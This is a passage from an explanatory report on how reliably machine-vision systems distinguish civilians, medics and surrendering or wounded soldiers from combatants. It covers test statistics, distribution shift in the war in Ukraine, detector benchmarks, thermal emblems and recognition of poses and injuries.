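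The volunteers were graduate students acting as users of mobility aids, and the researchers recorded everything in three sessions on one day. People who need a wheelchair or cane every day may sit and move differently.

For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA tested automatic braking by driving four cars towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, whereas the models AAA tested in 2019 had hit it every time. AAA then repeated the runs with the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers and first responders wear. The table shows how many collisions each of three cars avoided in five runs.

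| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A daytime test would have found no problem with the Honda or the Chevrolet. At night, high-visibility clothing coincided with worse results for the Honda and better results for the Chevrolet. A combined average would have hidden both changes.

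The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found equally irregular results in three other cars (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs. When the dummy wore white clothing, the Honda's average speed reduction was zero on an unlit road, 95% with moderate lighting and 62% with brighter lighting.

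Both organisations tested entire braking systems, so a collision does not prove that the image software failed to detect the dummy. The results are still a reason to test rescue workers and medics separately, because clothing that makes people easy for a driver to see does not always help a machine detect them.

### What an error-free test can prove

The Toyota stopped in all five night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, but five runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If the true failure rate were 45%, the chance of five successes in a row would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore excludes only failure rates above 45%.

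Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

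If a classifier makes no errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.99%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates the limit, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm, and the same warning applies to a classifier that made no errors in a small test.

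A single error weakens the result considerably. With one error in 300 cases, the observed rate is 0.33%, but the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

These numbers apply to each slice separately. Suppose testers want results for five kinds of protected person, by day and by night, at three distances, which makes 30 slices. To show that the false-combatant rate is below about 1% in every slice, they need to test 300 protected persons in each, or 9,000 in total, and find no errors. A limit of 0.1% would take 90,000 people, again with no errors. If they instead tested 3,000 people spread evenly over the slices and found no errors, they could claim a limit of 0.1% for that mixture of people, but only about 3% for any one slice.

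### Many frames, few independent cases

The formula requires independent cases, but frames from the same video are not independent. If a classifier mistakes a woman's umbrella for a rifle in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which analyses Japanese television news, notes that treating such frames as independent can understate uncertainty.

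Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of frames in a video and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results within a video. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every frame in a video gives the same result. The effective sample size is the total number of frames divided by the design effect.

Eighty videos of 41 frames each contain 3,280 frames. If the correlation between frames in the same video is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 40 × 0.5 = 21, so the frames are worth about 156 independent cases. If the classifier makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1.9%. Counting every frame as a separate case would understate that limit as 0.09%.

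Longer videos would barely increase the effective sample size. With 400 frames in each of the 80 videos, there would be 32,000 frames in total, but the effective sample size would be only about 160, which is the limit at that correlation however many frames are added. The testers need more videos, preferably of different people in different places.

Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to safety tests of AI models, where prompts often come in families with similar wording. With 25 prompts in a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the number of prompts.

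Testers seldom know the correlation precisely, and they can't estimate it from a test without errors. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends using the number of independent units as the main measure of sample size. In its example, 600 rows with 20 from each unit and a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 48 independent cases. For the 80 videos, the cautious approach is to count each video once, which puts the upper limit near 3.7%.

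A very large dataset can show only a few people or groups. One of the test videos used by Liu and colleagues contains 64,678 hand-checked boxes, but these belong to only 35 tracks, each following one person or group from frame to frame. The 7,770 boxes for cane users come from three tracks.

The *Model validation* guide also advises against splitting a unit between training and test data, which for video means keeping all the frames of a recording in one or the other. Liu and colleagues put frames from their third video in both. On the test frames from that video, the best tracking score for cane users was over 60%. On the second video, which they had kept out of training, every method scored below 10%. The scenes also differed, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap, but the lower figure better indicates how such a system would perform on a new recording.

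## How field conditions depart from the training data

In the Montreal test, the researchers filmed every cane user on the same day, yet tracking failed on a video they had kept out of training. In a war, a classifier may have to recognise people from a different population than those in its training images, filmed several years later and in another season.

### Shift as a change in probabilities

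Let *X* be the image of a person and *Y* the person's true class. The joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability of every combination of image and class. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, defines distribution shift as a difference between this joint distribution in the training data and in the data the classifier meets later:

P_train(*X*, *Y*) ≠ P_field(*X*, *Y*)

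There are two equivalent ways to split a joint distribution, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*|*Y*) P(*Y*) = P(*Y*|*X*) P(*X*)

The vertical bar means "given". P(*Y*) is the base rate of each class, and P(*X*|*Y*) describes how members of a class look. P(*X*) describes how common each kind of image is, whoever is in it. P(*Y*|*X*) is the chance that someone who looks a certain way belongs to a certain class. Researchers distinguish three main types of shift by which of these terms changes:

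- In covariate shift, P(*X*) changes but P(*Y*|*X*) does not.
- In label shift, also called prior probability shift, P(*Y*) changes but P(*X*|*Y*) does not.
- In concept shift, P(*Y*|*X*) itself changes, so the same appearance has a new meaning.

Suppose one in ten people in the training data who wear green jackets is a soldier. If green jackets become more common but one wearer in ten is still a soldier, that is covariate shift. If a brigade moves into town, and soldiers and civilians each dress as they did before, that is label shift. If the soldiers stop wearing green jackets and civilians start buying them as army surplus, that is concept shift. Several of these changes can happen at once.

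The training data may also contain so few images of a group that the classifier learns little about how its members look, or no images of a class at all. A common way to adapt to a shift is to give some training images more weight so that the training data resemble the field. Tasche notes that this relies on a rather strong assumption, namely that anything that can occur in the field had some chance of occurring in training. A class with no training images breaks this assumption, and reweighting can't correct for it because there are no images to reweight.

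### Five kinds of shift in the war in Ukraine

Most of the examples below are from Pokrovsk, a town in eastern Ukraine where heavy fighting had gone on for more than a year by late 2025. They come from news reports, often based on one side's account, and none measures a classifier's errors.

Weather changes the images a classifier receives. A senior Ukrainian officer, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *ISW*, said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into a town in fog or rain, compared with about 10 in fair conditions. Fog hides a family leaving on foot just as well. Altitude matters too, because a person seen from twice as far away fills a quarter as many pixels. A drone's movement blurs the image, and a thermal camera records heat instead of colour. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the range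 of automatic target recognition at up to 2 km in optimal conditions but 1 km on average in combat. These figures cover targets in general, not protected persons specifically.

Displacement changes the ratio of civilians to combatants. About 60,000 people lived in Pokrovsk before the 2022 invasion and about 1,500 in the summer of 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 soldiers were in the town at both times, and that a classifier labelled 90% of soldiers and 5% of residents as combatants. With 60,000 residents, it would label 540 soldiers and 3,000 residents as combatants, so its precision, the share of combatant labels that are correct, would be 15%. With 1,500 residents, it would label 540 soldiers and 75 residents as combatants, and precision would rise to 88%, but each remaining resident would still have a 5% chance of being mislabelled. Precision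 would fall again if residents returned.

In the field, a person in civilian clothing may be a soldier. Nynko and Sokolova-Stekh (2025), in *Ukraine*, a report for DW, quote a drone pilot who said that Russian soldiers entered Pokrovsk alone or in pairs, pretended to be civilians and went unnoticed for months. A reconnaissance officer told them it was very difficult to tell enemies from civilians. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian forces fight in Pokrovsk using sabotage teams, disguise as civilians* reports that Ukrainian forces sometimes detected disguised soldiers only once fighting had begun.

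Officials on the Russian side of the border with Ukraine worry that civilians will be mistaken for soldiers. The Moscow Times' *Ditch the Camo and Zs, Officials Tell Russians in Border Areas* (2026) reports that a district head in the Kursk region told civilians not to wear military uniforms or drive vehicles in khaki, dark green, grey or olive. The governor of neighbouring Belgorod urged civilians not to wear uniforms within 15 km of the border. A classifier that treats camouflage as the mark of a combatant will misclassify a farmer in a surplus army jacket, who is still a civilian.

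Soldiers in disguise also endanger real civilians indirectly. If engineers retrain a classifier on footage of such soldiers, it will learn that civilian clothes are weaker evidence that the wearer is protected. It may then label more civilians as combatants.

Civilians who stay behind when others flee often belong to groups that are rare in training data. In September 2024, The Christian Science Monitor's *‘I have nowhere to go’* described many of those still in Pokrovsk as vulnerable. A regional official quoted in Ukrinform's *Filashkin* later said that Russian troops had fired at women and elderly people who came out to charge their phones or fetch water. Displacement had therefore changed the makeup of the civilian population as well as its size. Peacetime street images may contain few frail people carrying water through rubble.

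Some things are missing from the training data altogether, such as the motor tiller, a small farm machine. ZMINA's *Ukrainian soldiers document Russian drone strike that killed three evacuating civilians* describes an attack on people fleeing on one. The Ukrainian brigade that filmed the attack called it deliberate, so it is not evidence of a classifier's mistake. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) lists the vehicle classes in MS COCO, a standard set of training images, as bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, truck, train, boat and airplane. A detector with only those classes can only mislabel a motor tiller or leave it unlabelled.

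### What engineers can detect without labels

An army in the field has plenty of images but seldom knows for certain who was in them. Engineers can still detect some changes in conditions without knowing anyone's legal status. For example, fog lowers contrast and greater altitude makes people appear smaller, and a program can compare these properties with those of the training images. This comparison does not measure how many people the classifier now mislabels.

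Guessing at that number can go badly wrong. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, the classifier labelled 185 of them as combatants under the original conditions and 355, or 17.75%, after conditions changed. Suppose an engineer sees only this increase and assumes that more combatants have arrived, while recall is still 90% and the false-combatant rate is still 5%. The share of combatants, *π*, would then have to satisfy

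0.90*π* + 0.05(1 − *π*) = 0.1775

This gives an estimated share of combatants of *π* = 15%, although they are still 5% of the people in view. The precision of the label "combatant" therefore appears to have risen from 49% to 76%, when it has actually fallen to 20% because the classifier has got worse.

A closer look at the images might expose this particular mistake, but no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work for every kind of shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same unlabelled data can be consistent with one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. Engineers therefore have to justify their assumption about the shift with other evidence.

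A change in what the inputs mean can be invisible to a program that monitors a classifier without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that anything such a program calculates depends only on the inputs, so if the mix of inputs stays the same, the results do too. In its tests, pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the mix of inputs does not, produced exactly zero change in every monitoring measure. The paper is not about images, but the argument applies to them. If as many people as before wear dark jackets but more of them are soldiers, the video looks the same, so the change stays hidden until someone finds out who they are. In practice, soldiers who change clothes also make uniforms rarer, which may be a clue that something has changed but does not show which of the people in dark jackets are soldiers.

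| Kind of shift | What unlabelled images can show | What requires people's true status |
|---|---|---|
| Changed images | A change in contrast, sharpness, scale or sensor | How many more errors result |
| Changed base rates | The new rates, but only if each class looks as it did before | Whether each class does look the same |
| Changed meaning | Nothing, if the mix of images stays the same | Who now wears which clothes |
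| Under-represented groups | Often, that unusual people or scenes are appearing | The error rate for the group |
| Absent classes | Sometimes, that an image resembles nothing in training | Which existing label the new cases receive |

*Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) concludes that only labelled data from the new setting can reduce the uncertainty caused by a shift. But those labels can be wrong, as with the armed herders in the earlier example. *Russia uses drones to target civilians in alarming development* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes a drone video of an attack on a civilian cyclist in Kherson. A Telegram channel affiliated with the Russian military posted the video with a caption about Ukrainian soldiers riding bicycles. Anyone who used the caption as a label would mark the cyclist as a combatant.

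### Why errors change as a war goes on

A classifier does not adapt to changes in the scene after training unless engineers update it. This matters even in peacetime. For the *Constellation Dataset* (2024), researchers filmed a city junction from a high fixed camera and compared images from 2019 and 2020 with images from 2023. Detectors trained on the 2023 images did significantly better on test images from the same year. The researchers recommend regularly updating the training data as standard procedure.

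Pokrovsk changed much faster. Over half of the district's 54,000 people had left by September 2024, and the town was nearly empty a year later. By then, according to the Ukrainian military statement in Ukrinform's *Pokrovsk after three years of war*, Russian attacks had hit homes, schools, kindergartens and grocery stores. Such damage changes the background behind everyone in view. A classifier that has learned to associate ruins with soldiers, as in the earlier example of soldiers and snow, would mistake more residents for soldiers as more of their street was destroyed.

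Tactics also changed. A Ukrainian soldier told the Kyiv Independent that the Russians had long ago stopped sending in 16 to 20 vehicles at a time. Forces News' *Masquerade warfare and barefoot infantry* describes small groups on motorcycles instead. Drones had made the roads so dangerous that most Ukrainian units walked to their positions, some for dozens of kilometres. Soldiers on foot or on motorcycles look more like civilians when there are no armoured vehicles beside them, so a classifier that relied on armoured vehicles to recognise soldiers would lose a useful clue.

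Some of these changes are responses to drones. *Уже почали соромитись своєї форми*, a Ukrainian report published by 24 Канал in June 2026, claimed that Russian soldiers in occupied Donetsk were dressing as civilians to avoid drone strikes. The advice to civilians in Kursk and Belgorod is also a response to drones. People who know they are being filmed change how they look, so using the system can cause field conditions to drift away from the training data.

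CSIS says recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data to stay accurate. But more training can make a system better in one setting and worse in another, a trade-off measured in a European test in 2026.

### Civilian detectors on military footage

Liezenga and colleagues, who work for research institutes and defence companies in six European countries, tested whether detectors trained on freely available civilian images would work on military footage. They used six versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, and two detectors based on a newer design called DETR. They tested each detector as published, and again after fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of images) on VisDrone, a set of 10,209 images taken by drones over Chinese cities and suburbs.

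The test footage, 3,316 frames from 80 videos, came from STORE, a project of the European Defence Fund. Annotators had marked 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles in the frames. The project has not published the footage, so none of the detectors can have been trained on it. Thirteen videos are aerial views of a military site in France, and the other 67 are ground views from a test facility in Norway. The weather ranged from snow to mild with some rain, and trees partly hid some of the people and vehicles.

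The best detector, a large version of RT-DETR, reached an average precision of 29.3% over all the footage. This score uses the common minimum overlap of 50% and covers people and vehicles together. The table gives average precision for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Aerial, as published | Aerial, fine-tuned | Ground, as published | Ground, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, large | 18.7% | 25.8% | 29.7% | 21.9% |
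| RT-DETR, medium | 17.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| YOLO-World | 15.8% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| YOLO11 | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |

Fine-tuning on drone images raised every detector's aerial score and lowered its ground score. The medium RT-DETR's aerial score rose by 9.6 points and its ground score fell by 8, but its combined score fell only from 27.1% to 26.7%.

Size made an even bigger difference. On a stricter measure, which averages over overlaps from 50% to 95%, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air, where "small" means an area of less than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). The man on the village road, who fills a few dozen pixels, is far below that limit. But before fine-tuning, every detector scored at least 58% for people who appeared large in the image. A demonstration at close range could therefore greatly overstate how well a detector finds people from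 a high drone.

Some detectors found a tank but drew the box without the gun barrel, so the box overlapped too little with the annotator's and the test counted the detection as wrong. These scores are therefore not miss rates. Liezenga and colleagues note that VisDrone contains no tanks, and they question whether such an error matters in practice. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of viewpoint and place, since all the aerial footage is French and all the ground footage is Norwegian. The aerial results come from only 13 videos.

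Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The low scores are consistent with this, but the study did not include a detector trained on STORE images. It therefore can't show how much of the difficulty came from the shift and how much from small or partly hidden objects, which would be hard for any detector.

For protected persons, the main limitation is that the test has a single class called "person". It measures whether a detector finds people, not whether a classifier can tell a civilian from a combatant or recognise someone who has surrendered. A detector could score 100% on STORE even if the classifier it fed labelled every person a combatant. The results are therefore relevant to the missed-person rate but not to the false-combatant rate.

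### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

Researchers have measured distribution shift for years, mostly with photographs of everyday objects. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test sets included ImageNetV2, a careful re-creation of the original test; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and ImageNet-A, a selection of photographs that an earlier classifier had got wrong. The study also added artificial noise, blur and weather to ordinary photographs.

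A classifier may score higher on a new test set only because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore calculated "effective robustness", which is a classifier's accuracy on the new test set minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard one. They found that robustness to artificial distortions was at best a weak predictor of robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several of these natural shifts, and a large gap remained between accuracy on the standard and new test sets. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets released soon afterwards, covers shifts closer to real use, such as wildlife cameras in new places and tissue slides from new hospitals.

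Vision-language models train on much more varied data, drawn from huge collections of images and text. Users can ask about an image in words instead of relying on a fixed list of classes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of 22 such models, reports that the early and influential model CLIP classifies images robustly under natural shifts. But it found that versions of CLIP trained for robustness could do worse on some naturally difficult images.

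*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions about images distorted in 133 ways, and reports its main results for nine of them. On a test of general visual understanding, making the image much darker lowered the nine models' accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, whereas mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points. The worst distortions, such as crude resizing or warping, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. The models got roughly 40% of the answers right without any image, so each model's worst distortion removed between 55% and 76% of the accuracy it gained from seeing the picture. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

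Most mild distortions did little harm, which is an improvement in some respects. But images that look fine to a person can still cause many errors, so testers can't judge by eye which conditions are hard for a classifier.

Unusual subjects were still difficult for object detectors in 2025. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) tests how well models detect things that are rare in internet images, including medical, satellite and industrial subjects. *Object Detection with Multimodal Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the best score on this test without extra training was a mean average precision of 15.7%. Newer models may well do better.

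Results for thermal images are mixed. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), the model Qwen2.5-VL answered 83% of questions correctly from colour images and 86% from infrared ones, but only 76% when it had both. *ThermEval* (2026) found that most models could tell a thermal image from a colour one but reasoned poorly about temperature. Some gave a standard body temperature instead of using the image.

*Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026) is more relevant to protected persons, because it tested whether seven models could recognise what people were doing. The models recognised broad activities but struggled with fine distinctions, such as those between coughing, sneezing and yawning. Additional reasoning helped only some of the models, and only slightly. Telling a wounded soldier from a resting one may also depend on small movements, though the study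 did not test this.

None of these studies measured how well a model recognises protected persons. Military researchers have also begun to test large pretrained models, but *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) covers 18 types of vehicle and no people. The largest model in *VLM-RobustBench* has 30 billion parameters, and the thermal study used models that can run on local hardware. Their results may be a fair guide to how well a model carried by a small drone would perform, but they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can perform.

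Better models can help most when the image contains the information needed, as in recognising a jacket through fog or identifying a motor tiller. They help less when the meaning of clothing changes. A model trained on photographs from before the war has learned who wore camouflage in Belgorod at that time, and recognising the jacket more accurately does not show who wears it now.

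## Experiments on recognising emblems, surrender and injury

Only a handful of experiments concern signs of protection. The ICRC has tested whether an emblem shows up on a thermal camera. An Australian project has published pictures of software labelling white flags and raised hands. Teams building rescue systems have measured how well software recognises wounds, but most of the wounded in their tests were healthy volunteers or manikins in make-up, and some were computer-generated. None of the experiments produced a false-combatant rate.

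### Emblems on thermal cameras

An ordinary red cross disappears in a thermal image because the red paint has the same temperature as the white background. In *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, Loye (1997) describes how the ICRC looked for a remedy between 1993 and 1995 by making crosses from adhesive tape that reflects heat strongly, so that the cross appears to have a different temperature from its background. The tape works best when it faces the sky, probably because the camera then picks up the cold sky's reflection.

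The first tests, with the Swiss defence procurement agency in 1993 and 1994, gave results that Loye calls satisfactory. A test at sea in March 1995 went less well. The ICRC fixed taped crosses of 1.3 square metres to a British lifeboat, and a helicopter with a thermal camera flew over it several times by day and by night. The crosses were hard to identify by day because they were fairly small, the sea looked uniform in the thermal image, and there was thick cloud and continuous rain. The cloud lifted in the evening, but the results improved only slightly.

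In November 1995 the ICRC placed four square flags on a roof, with sides of 10, 5, 3 and 2 metres, and a Swiss army aircraft with a thermal camera flew over them by day and by night. Loye calls the results very encouraging but stresses that size is all-important. No rain fell during the test, but dew formed on the flags' tape overnight and made the crosses harder to see.

Loye concludes that medical units need thermal tape wherever armed forces use thermal cameras. The tests support the claim that tape can make a large emblem visible, but the article gives no distances or recognition rates. In the tests, people looked at film, so the results don't show how often a classifier would find the same crosses.

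The results also do not apply to individual medics. The smallest flag covered four square metres. A cross on an armband might be 10 centimetres on each side, or 1/400 of that area, and it would rarely face the sky.

### Emblems found by software

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) ran a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew boxes round the tents and trucks, and smaller boxes round the red crosses on them. When the box for a cross lies inside the box for a tent, a simple program can infer that the cross is on the tent.

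The demonstration makes it plausible that ordinary software can find a large, clear emblem in colour video. It includes no count of the emblems the detector missed or the objects it mistook for emblems.

Devitt and colleagues want to use such software only to prevent attacks. Their "minimally-just" AI would detect protected symbols, protected places and basic signs of surrender, and could then call off a strike. They describe it as a safety net. If the software detects a red cross that the crew overlooked, it may save lives, and if it misses one, the crew is no worse off. This last point assumes that crews keep looking just as carefully when they know the software is also checking. The drawback for the attacker is that it will sometimes abandon a lawful strike because the software detected an emblem that wasn't there.

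The paper suggests that this technology might have saved medical workers in Yemen, where air strikes hit hospitals that displayed a red crescent and had reported their locations. But it also acknowledges that infrared sensors would be as much of a problem for a detector as for a pilot.

Hinck and colleagues propose to get round the limits of paint by adding radar and radio signals to the visible emblem. A hospital would be protected in five steps:

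1. The hospital transmits a radar signal reserved for protected sites.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and works out the transmitter's position, using GPS to establish its own.
3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site exists at that position.
4. The weapon sends a radio request to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the tag to reply.
5. When the reply arrives, the weapon stops its attack and steers away.

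Hinck and colleagues propose this design but report no experiment with it. They acknowledge that the weapon may be unable to reach the database, in which case a person might have to decide. Armies would also have to refit or retire older weapons. Wounded soldiers and mobile medical teams cannot carry a radar transmitter, so the scheme protects only buildings and perhaps tents. For people on the move, the proposal relies on tagged weapons and recognising wounds and gestures in images.

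Misuse is a harder problem for an invisible emblem, such as a radio signal, than for a painted one. Anyone can photograph a red cross on an ammunition store, and the publicity discourages others from doing the same, but a photograph can't show a radio signal. A drone with a poor data link might turn away from a falsely marked building without its operators finding out. Armies that suspect this would have little reason to let the signal stop their weapons.

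Hinck and colleagues propose authentication. Web browsers check that a website is genuine using a digital certificate, a small file signed by an organisation the browser trusts. A neutral authority such as the ICRC could sign certificates for hospitals in the same way, and revoke those of anyone who misused them. One practical obstacle is that a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, while a simple radio tag holds about one. A certificate also proves only that the authority approved the site, so someone still has to check that the building remains a hospital.

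Authentication cannot protect a hospital whose signal is jammed or make an attacker obey the signal. Hinck and colleagues note that a state could switch the feature off and blame a software fault. They also cite attacks on hospitals at Kunduz in Afghanistan in 2015 and al-Atareb in Syria in 2021, even though the warring parties had received the hospitals' coordinates. A better emblem helps when an attacker would otherwise overlook a hospital, but much less when the attacker has the location and fails to use it or ignores it.

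### Surrender and the position of the body

Two companies in the Australian project, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, also ran trials on recognising surrender. Devitt and colleagues reproduce three enlarged examples: a person without a uniform holding a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands in the air, separated from an AK-47 rifle. They also suggest tracking people over time, so that software could detect someone holding a gun, dropping it and then raising both hands.

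Following the whole sequence is sensible, since a single frame may not show whether a raised hand is part of a surrender. But three successful examples do not give a failure rate, and the paper does not report how many people took part or how many gestures the software missed. It therefore offers little support for the claim in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that machines can reliably recognise the usual gestures, or for any manufacturer's claim that its sentry gun recognises raised hands. Whether or not recognising surrender requires reading intentions, a system first has to detect the gesture, and only error counts can show how often it does.

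Devitt and colleagues also suggest that soldiers could surrender by radio beacon or text message. That would help people who are not visible on camera, provided they have a working device and the attacker is monitoring for such signals.

Software usually recognises postures, such as raised hands, by pose estimation. A program finds a person in the image and estimates where the joints are. A common format has 17 points: the nose, and the left and right eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Each point has a position in the image and a probability. A second program then classifies the arrangement, and might, for example, treat two wrists well above the shoulders as raised hands. This method ignores clothing and background, which should help when those change. However, none of the 17 points is a finger, so the points alone cannot show whether a hand is empty.

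The camera's angle matters a great deal because a wrist held above the head appears higher in the image than the shoulder from eye level, but this difference disappears from directly overhead, where the head, shoulders and raised wrists all appear close together. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) list newer pose estimators designed for aerial video, but still describe views from above, small figures and limbs hidden behind the body as obstacles to recognising what people are doing.

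When a person is far enough away, their joints can't be made out in the image. If the man on the village road is 1.8 metres tall and fills 12 pixels from head to foot, each pixel covers 15 centimetres, so his forearm is less than two pixels long.

### A test with aiming poses

The Australian pictures have no published error rates for surrender poses, but a test on the opposite kind of pose, aiming a weapon, gives some idea of the difficulty. Aljawaheri, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, described the test in 2024 in *Zero-shot neuro-symbolic parsing of body keypoints*. "Zero-shot" means that they did not train the system on examples of the poses. They used two existing pose estimators and wrote rules about the relative positions of the hands, elbows and shoulders.

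The main test used images from YouTube in which the people were large and close. With the pose estimator MMPose, recall for aiming was 75% and precision was 83%. With YOLOv8x-pose, recall was 81% and precision was 73%, so more than a quarter of the "aiming" labels were wrong.

Everyone in the test images was holding a weapon, including the people the researchers labelled neutral, so these figures do not describe civilians. The test contained no photographers, farmers with tools or people who had thrown down a rifle. The rules also don't depend on whether a weapon is present. The rule for aiming a rifle requires the hands to be near shoulder height and the elbows not to be. As worded, it might also fit someone holding up a camera, or someone with bent arms and open palms. A test for protected persons would need many people in those positions.

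The researchers then tested the system on three short videos from a field trial in Germany. In two of them the person was about 250 pixels tall, and with MMPose the system correctly labelled about 95% and 99% of the frames that showed aiming. With YOLOv8x-pose it succeeded in only a few frames per video, even though the earlier results suggested that the figures were large enough. In the third video the person's upper body measured about 35 by 35 pixels, and the labels were unreliable. In one frame the pose estimator placed the person's joints in a tree. After the researchers enhanced the images, the system recognised the aiming pose in 66% of frames. The hundreds of frames come from only three videos, so they amount to very few independent cases.

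Shrinking the YouTube images gave rough minimum sizes for the upper body of about 30 by 30 pixels for MMPose and 50 by 60 for YOLOv8x-pose. Even when the whole image was only 13 by 7 pixels, MMPose still led to a correct label for roughly a third of the people. Some of these correct labels may be luck, because MMPose places every joint somewhere, whether or not it is visible. This part of the test also included only people who were aiming, so it did not measure how many people who were not aiming would have received the same label.

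Aljawaheri and colleagues say their rules assume a camera roughly at eye level, and they leave partly hidden people to future work. Pose estimators have improved since 2024, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The gap in the test population matters more, because a better estimator would not fill it.

Some newer datasets have no category for surrender. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) contains 7,985 annotated images with four classes: tank, drone, people and soldier. Under this scheme, a surrendering man in uniform has the same label as any other soldier.

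### Wounds in staged and generated images

Injury has attracted more research than surrender, largely because rescuers want to find casualties quickly. Real images of injuries are scarce. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) describes a collection made with actors and manikins in moulage, which is make-up that imitates wounds. A session of about four hours usually yielded only 8 to 16 usable images. The full set has 362 images of 211 subjects, which would take 90 to 180 hours to photograph at that rate. Image generators produced at least 2,000 pictures per class in under 48 hours on a single processor.

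The team started with 566 images and removed those with poor quality or ambiguous labels. This is a reasonable way to prepare training data, but a test on the remaining images will be easier than recognition in the field. When reviewers disagree about how to label an image, an attacker who sees the same scene should also be in doubt.

*Advancing Cache-Based Few-Shot Classification via Patch-Driven Relational Gated Graph Attention* (Ahmad, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection, generated entirely by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It has 3,000 pictures of injured soldiers and 3,000 of uninjured ones, with varied terrain, smoke, equipment and poses. The researchers adapted the vision-language model CLIP to tell the two groups apart. The adapted model was right 67.8% of the time when trained on one example of each class, and 94.9% of the time with 16. An earlier method reached 54.5% and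 85.1% on the same task.

A few examples therefore help a lot on these pictures, but how much they would help with real soldiers is unknown, because the test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures. The researchers labelled a picture "injured" if they had asked the generator to draw an injured soldier, and the generator tends to draw blood, bent limbs and damaged equipment. A soldier knocked unconscious by a blast may show none of these. The single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the classifier made. If half the test pictures showed injured soldiers, the classifier could have recognised anywhere from about 90% to 100% of them and still scored 94.9%.

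Thermal images of casualties are even scarcer. A project at Carnegie Mellon University trains a model to generate them from colour photographs. These images may teach a classifier roughly what casualties look like in infrared, but they are not measurements of heat, so tests of thermal recognition still need real recordings.

### Casualties seen from a drone

For ATRACT, a British project to help medics decide whom to treat first, Ahmad and colleagues filmed healthy teenage cadets with a small drone. The cadets acted out four kinds of injured behaviour (an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two kinds of uninjured behaviour (crawling and running). They also wore chest straps that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. The best systems recognised the behaviour correctly in 85.7% of cases using video and sensors together, compared with 71.4% using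 video alone.

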